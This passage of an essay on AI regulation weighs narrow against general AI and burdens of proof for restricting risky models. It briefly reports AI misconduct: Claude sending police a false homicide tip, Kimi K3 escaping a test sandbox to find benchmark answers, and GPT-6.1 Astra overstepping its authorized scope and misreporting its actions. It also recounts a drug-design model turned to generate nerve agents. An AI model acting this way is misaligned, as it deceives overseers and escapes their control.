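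The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would keep AI general but remove its agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. To stop it from developing goals, they would give it a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world. They might also ask it only hypothetical questions, so that its answers would have less chance to influence events. The AI could suggest experiments, but a human scientist would decide whether to run them. Someone could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having a computer carry out the answers.

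In an older proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI could be a large collection of services instead of a single mind. A service does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*. Translating a document would be one example. Drexler called the collection "comprehensive AI services", and he explained in a talk, EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The services can even include AI research itself, as he wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*.

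Only the single-purpose tools among these designs are strictly narrow. A fair test of necessity would count all the designs as possible alternatives, including a general system that can't act by itself. But Scientist AI was a research proposal in 2025, so it could not yet help cure anyone.

### Whether safer AI can supply the same benefits

AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow AI can be an equally effective alternative. In 2020 it predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which can take months or years, and two of its creators later shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By Aguirre's figures, it needed about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model GPT-4. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that DeepMind's weather model, GraphCast, was more accurate than the leading conventional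 system on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

Both tasks suited narrow AI because the developers could define a good prediction exactly and had decades of measurements to train on. Aguirre (2024) argued in a talk that if people can specify a task clearly, someone can probably train a system to do it better than any human. Much of science is harder to specify. A doctor investigating an unexplained illness has to decide what to measure, read papers from several fields and notice when everyone has been asking the wrong question. Fairly small AI systems can drive reasonably well, but Aguirre notes that even driving requires an extensive understanding of the world to be as reliable as people need.

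The strongest evidence for general models comes from mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched them, according to the announcement as quoted by Willison (2026). The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year and had a breakthrough in August. They relied heavily on Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, neither of which is a specialized mathematics program.

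More results soon followed. OpenAI released hundreds in October, and the average one took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found by an internal Claude model. In physics, von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) recounts that he challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his former field that he expected to be very hard, and that Claude did it within about a month.

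These achievements are weaker evidence about cures. Kovac writes in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may be years away or may never come. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also of limited practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm just checks every possibility on any problem small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Mathematicians value such results for their own sake, but someone exposed to a risk of extinction might reasonably want practical benefits in return.

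Researchers have also given specialized and general models the same scientific questions, and the general models usually score higher. In *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), general models consistently outperformed science-specialized ones, with one exception, and their lead was larger in logical reasoning than in scientific knowledge. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested reasoning about experimental evidence, and 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent while four specialized ones averaged 25.0 percent. The specialized models may have scored lower because of their size or training rather than their specialization.

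*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) removed one of those differences by comparing a general model with a specialized biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, and the specialized model scored 2.57. On a protein function task, their scores were 72.70 and 19.79. But the general model was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language.

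Specialization helps with some kinds of output. The model in *S1-Omni* (2026) combines a shared core with specialized ways of producing results such as molecular graphs and three-dimensional coordinates, and it did better overall than the general-purpose models tested against it. In astronomy, general models did well on correctness, while specialized ones had other advantages, such as running on a laboratory's own computers (*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, 2026).

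Most of the specialized models in these studies are language models with extra scientific training. They resemble general chatbots more than they resemble AlphaFold, so their low scores are only weak evidence against narrow tools.

Scientists can also use AlphaFold alongside existing general models, so a more dangerous model should be compared with that combination. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth." Perhaps they could, but GPT-4 could not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so stopping there would have meant giving up some scientific progress.

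Aguirre accepts that curing every disease will take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost." If so, narrow AI is not as effective as AGI for this purpose, and advocates of narrow AI have to show that the time AGI would save is not worth the extra risk.

### Whether narrow AI is safer

AlphaFold only predicts protein structures, so it can't copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off. It also couldn't have sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, as Claude did. If the main danger is losing control of AI, narrow tools are clearly safer.

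Narrow AI systems can still be dangerous if misused. Urbina and colleagues described an example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company designed drugs with a narrow AI model that normally avoided toxic molecules. As an experiment, they made it seek toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of these molecules, and turning a design into a weapon takes skill and equipment. Aguirre thinks that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

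Whether narrow AI is safer overall depends on how likely a loss of control is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model has a 0.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of control and a 0.2 percent chance of causing one through misuse. Suppose also that a set of powerful biology tools could cause a catastrophe only through misuse, and that the chance of this is 0.4 percent. The tools are safer, at 0.4 percent against 1 percent. But someone who put the general model's loss-of-control risk at only 0.1 percent would think the general model safer, at 0.3 percent. A government could change this result by restricting who may use the biology tools.

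People can also connect narrow tools to a general model. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), Bran and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. The system, ChemCrow, planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and had a robotic laboratory carry it out. Each tool was limited, but connecting them to GPT-4 produced an agent that could act in the physical world.

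Aguirre hopes to get the benefits of such combinations by keeping people in charge of them and making sure no single component comes close to AGI. He admits that the dangerous combination of the three properties is hard to avoid, because pushing one very far tends to increase the others. Human supervision is also slow and expensive, so a company would be tempted to let the system approve its own steps. Regulators would have to inspect how dangerous each tool is by itself, how the tools fit together, and who can stop them.

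### How the goal changes the answer

A developer whose goal is to predict protein structures does not need to train a more capable general model, because AlphaFold already does that, but few developers would describe their goal so narrowly.

A more common promise is that AI will cure cancer. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* points out that this promise is powerful because it makes anyone who wants to slow AI down seem to be letting patients die. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky disputes the promise in Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, arguing that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back progress more than a lack of intelligence does. The AI critic Gary Marcus agreed with much of her essay in *F Cancer*.

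If Javorsky is right, the alternatives to general AI include better data and less medical bureaucracy, as well as narrow AI. She isn't neutral, because she works for the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which campaigns against superintelligence. But greater intelligence plainly can't shorten some delays, such as the years a cancer drug spends in trials.

A developer could choose a broader goal, such as speeding up all of science or responding to any emergency. *The costs of caution* imagines 100 million highly competent remote workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, planning how to make and distribute a drug and coaching the people who did the physical work. No single narrow tool could replace them. One reply to the post was that such benefits don't require AGI. A collection of tools could handle some of the planning, but nobody can build a tool in advance for every problem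 an emergency might bring, so a general system has an advantage here.

If the goal is to build general AI before a rival does, general AI is necessary by definition, just as the words "same question" protected virologists' experiments. A regulator should ask what winning the race is for. If the purpose is national security, safer projects may serve it too. Aguirre suggests a government program to rewrite existing software so that its security can be proved, which would protect a country against a rival's AI without producing another dangerous system.

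Critics of general AI can also define the goal in a way that favors their conclusion. If they count only the benefits that narrow tools already provide, general AI will always look unnecessary. It is fairer to compare the benefits people would receive from each kind of AI and when they would receive them.

The table assumes that a more capable general AI would certainly deliver each benefit five years earlier than safer AI would. The death tolls for malaria and cancer are rough current figures, and the last row is invented. The break-even risk is the chance of the general AI killing all eight billion people that would make the expected deaths from using it equal the deaths from waiting for safer AI.

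| Goal | Deaths prevented each year | Deaths from waiting five years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure malaria | 600,000 | 3 million | 0.04% |
| Cure cancer | 10 million | 50 million | 0.6% |
| Prevent a third of all deaths | 20 million | 100 million | 1.25% |

At a 1 percent risk of extinction, preventing a third of all deaths is enough to justify the faster route, but preventing deaths from either malaria or cancer is not. The result also depends on how much time general AI would save. If clinical trials caused most of the delay and general AI saved only one year, the break-even risk in the last row would fall to 0.25 percent, and a 1 percent risk would no longer be justified.

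### Making a general model safer

A developer can also keep a model general while removing some of its dangerous knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. It had picked up the ability from security material in its general training data and from security exercises in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

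It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code. A version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81 percent.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that increase, or about a sixth. Most of the increase seems to have come from making the model better at programming in general, which also makes it useful.

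The released model is still excellent at programming. It scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. If removing the security material did little or no harm to ordinary coding, the necessity condition favors the released version over the more dangerous one. Security teams did lose something, though, because they need to find flaws in order to fix them. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review.

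Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But Moonshot can't recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can add safeguards later or withdraw it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Offering K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's own servers would have been safer, though users couldn't have run it privately or modified it freely.

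Removing hacking material also does little to stop a model from acting on its own. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which required some autonomy as well as technical skill. Bengio's approach addresses autonomy and Moonshot's addresses skill, so a cautious developer might want both.

Moonshot could measure the effect of its precaution because it had trained a version without the precaution. To find out whether a safer model would be equally useful, a regulator would need the same kind of comparison, but usually only the developer has the data and computing power to make one.

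## Who has to prove that a risk is necessary

When nobody has compared a model with a safer version, a regulator still has to decide whether the developer may go ahead. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence, how strong it must be, and who loses if it is inconclusive.

Suppose critics say that a safer model would be just as useful as the one a company plans to release. The company disagrees, and the evidence on both sides is weak. The company may then release its model if the critics have to prove their claim, but not if it has to prove them wrong.

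### Proof in health, speech and chemicals

Childress and colleagues place the "burden of moral proof" on whoever wants to use force. The burden is fairly light, since a good-faith belief with supportable reasons is often enough. They don't say what should happen if the reasons for and against detaining a patient are equally good, though presumably the patient would stay free.

American courts demand more under strict scrutiny. When someone challenges a law that restricts speech because of its content, the government has to prove that the challenger's proposed alternatives would be less effective. The U.S. Supreme Court (2004) applied this rule in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* to a federal law meant to keep children away from online pornography. The main alternative was filtering software, and the Court kept the law on hold because the government hadn't shown that filters would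 be less effective.

Judges who agree that the government bears the burden of proof can still disagree about whether it has met it. In early 2021 California allowed no more than three households to gather in a private home, for prayer or anything else, but allowed more in shops, hair salons and indoor restaurants. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court said that California had to show that worship at home was more dangerous than those activities even with the same precautions. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought it already had. She cited undisputed testimony from the state's experts that people talk for longer at social gatherings, that homes are smaller and less well ventilated, and that guests are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance.

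European chemicals law places the burden on companies instead. A company needs authorization to sell a substance on the European Union's list of very dangerous chemicals. If it can't adequately control the risk, it has to show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. These conditions closely resemble proportionality and necessity. Unlike the American rules on pathogen research, they apply to companies that spend their own money.

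The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) concerned two lead pigments used in paint for bridges and yellow road markings. The pigments can cause cancer and harm human reproduction. The European Commission authorized them in 2016, although one member state had banned them in road markings 20 years earlier and evidently managed without them. The Commission granted the authorization first and only then told the companies using the pigments to send in proof that they needed them.

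Sweden sued and won. The judges held that the Commission had to resolve doubts about alternatives before granting authorization, and could grant it only if any remaining doubts were negligible. They didn't ask the manufacturer for absolute certainty.

The Commission had argued that it could reject any alternative that performed even slightly worse than the pigments. The judges replied that such a rule would be unlawful because it would tend to prevent companies from ever replacing dangerous substances. Under the American pathogen framework of 2017, by contrast, a scientist could reject a much safer method because it was slightly less effective. If an AI regulator took the European approach, a safer model could count as an alternative even if it was somewhat less capable, though the regulator would still have to decide how large a loss of capability was acceptable.

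An alternative also has to be available. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a substance or technology that is still in research and development doesn't count. If a suitable alternative is on the market but the applicant can't use it yet, the applicant may still get authorization by submitting a substitution plan with a timetable for switching. Under a similar rule for AI, existing models and tools such as AlphaFold would count as alternatives, but a design that was still a research proposal would not. This would favor developers, since a safer design may remain a proposal only because nobody has paid to build it.

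In the pigment case, the transitional rules allowed the manufacturer to keep selling while it waited for a decision, so canceling the authorization would have let it sell the pigments without the limits the Commission had imposed. The Court therefore left the authorization in place until the Commission decided again. An AI law could have the same problem. If a company may train its model while a regulator considers the evidence, every delay in the review benefits the company, whoever officially bears the burden of proof.

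### Whether the milder option starts ahead

These rules all give one side an advantage before anyone looks at the evidence. Ethicists disagree about whether the least restrictive alternative should give one too.

In *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, Johnson and Matlock (2022) accept a presumption in favor of the less restrictive policy. They imagine a gene that makes bacteria resistant to an important group of antibiotics. One policy restricts those antibiotics only in hospitals. The other also bans them on farms, fines farmers who keep using them, and taxes some other farm antibiotics. Johnson and Matlock think supporters of the second policy have to justify it, which they could do by showing that it would be significantly more effective and that its burdens would fall on the people responsible for the problem. Scientists often lack the data for either claim, so Johnson and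 Matlock want researchers to collect it.

Fumagalli rejects the presumption. On his reading, the least restrictive alternative only helps officials choose between policies that are otherwise similar. If the farm policy would save more lives, the two aren't similar, and officials needn't start by favoring the milder one.

Fumagalli also distinguishes two possible meanings of a presumption against restrictive policies. It could mean that supporters of the stricter policy need stronger evidence than their opponents do. Criminal courts require this of prosecutors because convicting an innocent person is normally worse than acquitting a guilty one. But nobody has shown that restricting people's freedom is generally worse than leaving them exposed to drug-resistant infections. Alternatively, the presumption could mean only that restrictiveness counts against a policy, other things being equal.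 Ineffectiveness and unfairness also count against a policy in this way, so singling out restrictiveness is misleading.

Fumagalli cites Childress and colleagues to support his modest reading, but he quotes their least infringement condition. Their necessity condition does place the burden on people who favor force, so Johnson and Matlock could cite the same paper. Fumagalli's argument about criminal courts is stronger, because in it he explains what anyone who wants an unequal burden must show.

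Julian Koplin and Michael Selgelid question burdens of proof more generally. In *Burden of proof in bioethics* (2015), they conclude that policymakers bear the burden and have to choose the policy with the best reasons behind it. Their later article, *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof*, develops their objections in response to the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards. She argues that because people die for lack of kidneys and a legal market could supply more, anyone who wants to keep the ban on kidney sales has to prove that it is justified.

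Koplin and Selgelid reply that her opponents could just as easily start from the danger that poor people would face pressure to sell, and demand that she prove the market harmless. The AI debate has the same problem. A developer can start from the patients who will die without new medicines, and a critic can start from the people exposed to a catastrophe. Each can tell the other to prove their case.

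They also object to the evidence that Radcliffe Richards demands. She dismisses studies of black markets and wants results from legal, regulated ones, so her opponents could prove that a legal market was harmful only after the government had allowed it. A similar standard would be even less reasonable for AI, because people can't wait for evidence from an extinction.

They also object that weak arguments can add up. A car buyer might choose the safest model over a cheaper one, and over a more reliable one, but not over one that is both cheaper and more reliable. Similarly, a regulator who considered each warning sign about an AI model separately might dismiss them all, even if together they were a good reason to stop.

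Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that one-sided burdens are exceptions that belong mainly in law and formal debate, and that elsewhere everyone has to give reasons for their claims. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, argues that rules assigning the burden by a claim's form, by how strongly people believe it, or by its consequences all fail.

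But a licensing decision is a legal one and needs a default, because a regulator has to either allow the release or forbid it, even if the philosophical question is still open. Koplin and Selgelid are right that the default shouldn't depend on who speaks first. It could depend instead on how bad it would be to wrongly allow the release and how bad it would be to wrongly forbid it.

### How sure a regulator needs to be

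A regulator can mistakenly restrict a harmless model or mistakenly allow a harmful one. Let *R* be the loss from the first mistake, *H* the loss from the second, and *p* the probability that the model will cause harm if the regulator allows it. For now, assume a restriction would prevent the harm.

If the regulator restricts the model, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − *p*) × *R*. If the regulator allows it, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Restriction is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as:

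*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

The legal scholar John Kaplan used this reasoning in 1967 to work out how sure a jury should be before it convicts. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the jury should be at least 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure of guilt (Jellema 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*). Doctors reason similarly. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

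The table applies the formula to a one-year delay of an AI model, with invented figures.

| Harm the regulator fears | Cost of a needless delay (*R*) | Cost of allowing the harm (*H*) | Delay if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $30 billion | $10 billion | 75% |
| Extinction | 20 million deaths | 8 billion deaths | 0.25% |

In the cyberattack case, delaying a harmless model is worse than allowing a dangerous one, so the regulator needs strong evidence of danger to justify a delay. In the extinction case, allowing a dangerous model is 400 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, so a small probability of danger is enough.

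If wrongly restricting a model and wrongly leaving it unrestricted were equally bad, the regulator would need to be only 50 percent sure that a restriction was necessary, and neither side would bear a heavier burden of proof. A heavier burden on one side is justified only if one mistake is worse than the other. Requiring the regulator to be 90 percent sure implies that a needless restriction is nine times as bad as the harm it is meant to prevent. That might be true of a rule against chatbots that give bad cooking advice, but it can't be true of a one-year delay to prevent extinction.

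Kaplan's version counts only mistakes, and several lawyers have objected that correct decisions have value too. Jellema gives an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who scored a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a mistaken acquittal at −1 and a mistaken conviction at −10. Convicting an innocent person is then 10 points worse than acquitting them, while acquitting a guilty person is 2 points worse than convicting them. The threshold for conviction becomes 10/12, or 83 percent. The harm of each mistake should therefore be measured as the difference in value between the wrong decision and the right one. For a needless delay, that difference is the benefit the new model would have added to those of existing models.

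A low threshold also means that most restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a regulator delayed 400 models that each had a 0.25 percent chance of causing extinction, about 399 of the delays would have been unnecessary. Jellema writes about punishing or detaining people who might commit crimes in the future, where such a ratio would be horrifying. Courts have good reason to require clear and convincing evidence before confining a patient, because each person has a claim not to lose their freedom over something they will probably never do. A company's claim to release a product without delay is much weaker.

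Deciding where the probability should come from is harder. If some experts put the risk at 0.01 percent and others at 10 percent, they will disagree about whether it is above the threshold, and the regulator can't use the formula to decide whom to believe. Jellema notes that some authors and legal systems also call for a standard for how confident a court must be in the probability itself. A regulator could similarly require estimates to be based on tests of the model, where possible, and not only on general hopes or fears about AI.

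Developers hold most of that evidence, so they should supply it. The side that has to supply the evidence doesn't have to be the side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a tax authority can require a business to produce its accounts without presuming that it has cheated.

Critics should also bear some of the burden. Allen and Selgelid argue that people who claim an alternative would be equally effective need to offer evidence, since otherwise anyone could delay a useful measure by imagining a better one. A reasonable procedure for AI might resemble *Ashcroft*, with the developer in the government's place. Critics would identify a plausible safer option, and the developer would then have to show that this option wouldn't deliver enough of the benefit.

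### The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway

The formula assumed that restricting a model prevents the harm, but developers often dispute this. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic called its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is "coming regardless," it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with the technology's impact on society.

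These are claims of necessity. The goal is to make the arrival of powerful AI safer, and the companies argue that they can't do this nearly as well if they trail their rivals. If they are right, a regulator that stops one of them prevents less harm than it expects. Suppose that a delay would avert only one in ten extinctions, because a rival would usually release an equally dangerous model. The threshold for a delay in the extinction example would then rise from 0.25 percent to about 2.4 percent, which is a large change, but the danger would still matter.

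To support the claim, a company would first have to show how soon its rivals would catch up if it stopped. The evidence on this is fairly good, at least for a company acting alone. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only months behind the best closed models, so if one American company stopped, others would probably still develop similar abilities before long.

The company would also have to show that its presence at the frontier makes AI safer overall, which depends on whether rivals adopt its precautions or just try harder to beat it. And it would have to rule out less risky options, such as studying safety on slightly older models or developing advanced models without selling them. Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Charter measures any of this.

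The claim's success therefore depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic could probably meet the light burden that Childress and colleagues set, since it seems to believe its argument and gives reasons for it. But it would almost certainly fail under the European chemicals rule, because the remaining doubts are far from negligible. A company that exposes everyone to a catastrophic risk should have to meet a standard closer to the European one.

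The argument that careful developers should lead also cannot justify every competitor at once. Suppose three companies are racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent if the first leads, 6 percent if the second does and 8 percent if the third does. The argument then supports only the first company, and implies that the other two should drop out or help it. OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning in its Charter, where it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. But each company can believe that it is the careful one, and the public has no neutral ranking to consult.

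Even the first company's 4 percent risk is necessary only if the three companies can't agree to slow down. Powerful AI may be coming regardless of what any one of them does, but whether it comes depends on what all three do. A company that justifies its risk by saying powerful AI is coming anyway should therefore say what agreement or law would lead it to stop, and support efforts to bring one about. If it opposes every such rule, it helps preserve the conditions it uses as an excuse.

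### Necessity that someone helped create

Some developers have also contributed to the race that they say leaves them no choice. For example, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted Google to speed up its own AI products. Public health officials have faced a similar objection.

*Cause for coercion* (Smith 2024) discusses the tuberculosis epidemic that led New York to lock up patients in the early 1990s. The physician Richard Coker had argued that the city let the disease spread by ignoring experts to save money and failing to care for poor and homeless people. By the time the city acted, detention seemed necessary. The least restrictive alternative test, as usually stated, compares only the options available when a government acts, so a government can pass it even after neglecting every milder option it once had.

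Smith considers an argument about self-defense from the philosopher Daniel Schwartz, in which a woman destroys her own escape route and then has to shoot an attacker to survive. Schwartz thinks she has still breached the requirement of necessity, because she gave up a less harmful option earlier. He doesn't conclude that she must let the attacker kill her. Because her life is at risk, we can't blame her for shooting, only for destroying the escape route.

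Smith reaches a similar view about governments. A government's past neglect shouldn't automatically rule out coercion, because the public would then suffer twice for its failure. A government that made an epidemic worse may even have a stronger duty to protect people from it. But it remains accountable for the neglect and for the coercion it could have avoided.

This reasoning helps a government more than it helps an AI company. If Congress passes no mild AI rules for years and then faces an urgent danger, it could still order a pause, because its earlier failure is no reason to leave people unprotected. A company that continues to build dangerous models may be adding to the danger, so it can use Smith's argument only if it has good evidence that the public would be less safe if it stopped. The company also has less at stake than the woman in Schwartz's example, who faces her own death, because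 stopping would mainly mean losing its business.

Schwartz also considers the defense that earlier choices no longer matter because a later threat is a new one, but doesn't think the passage of time alone turns one threat into another. A rival's stronger model is usually a further step in the same race, though a developer might call each release a new threat.

Smith also argues that people who most oppose coercion should strongly support early prevention. Someone who dislikes bans on hospital visitors, for example, should welcome better ventilation and vaccination programs, which make bans less likely. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that fears a pause should support testing requirements now. If it lobbies against them, it has less reason to complain when a government later says that nothing milder than a pause will work in time.

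### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company had intended to offer the model in ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

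The cancellation is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back a finished model despite competition. OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, because of its own safety tests. A developer that says competition makes every release necessary now has to explain why OpenAI did not need to release this model.

OpenAI was in a comfortable position, however, because its customers already had new models to use. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

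The wait was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The company canceled only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model already existed, which would still concern anyone worried about risks inside the laboratory.

The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI could stop frontier development for several years, but it does suggest that short delays impose little burden. If a year's delay leads to 20 million deaths, as in the extinction example, a month's delay leads to about 1.7 million, and the threshold falls from 0.25 percent to about 0.02 percent. The lower threshold applies only if a month is long enough to remove the danger. A month may have been enough for a model that overstepped its instructions, but a developer that doesn't know how to control a much more capable system can't promise to learn how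 in a month.
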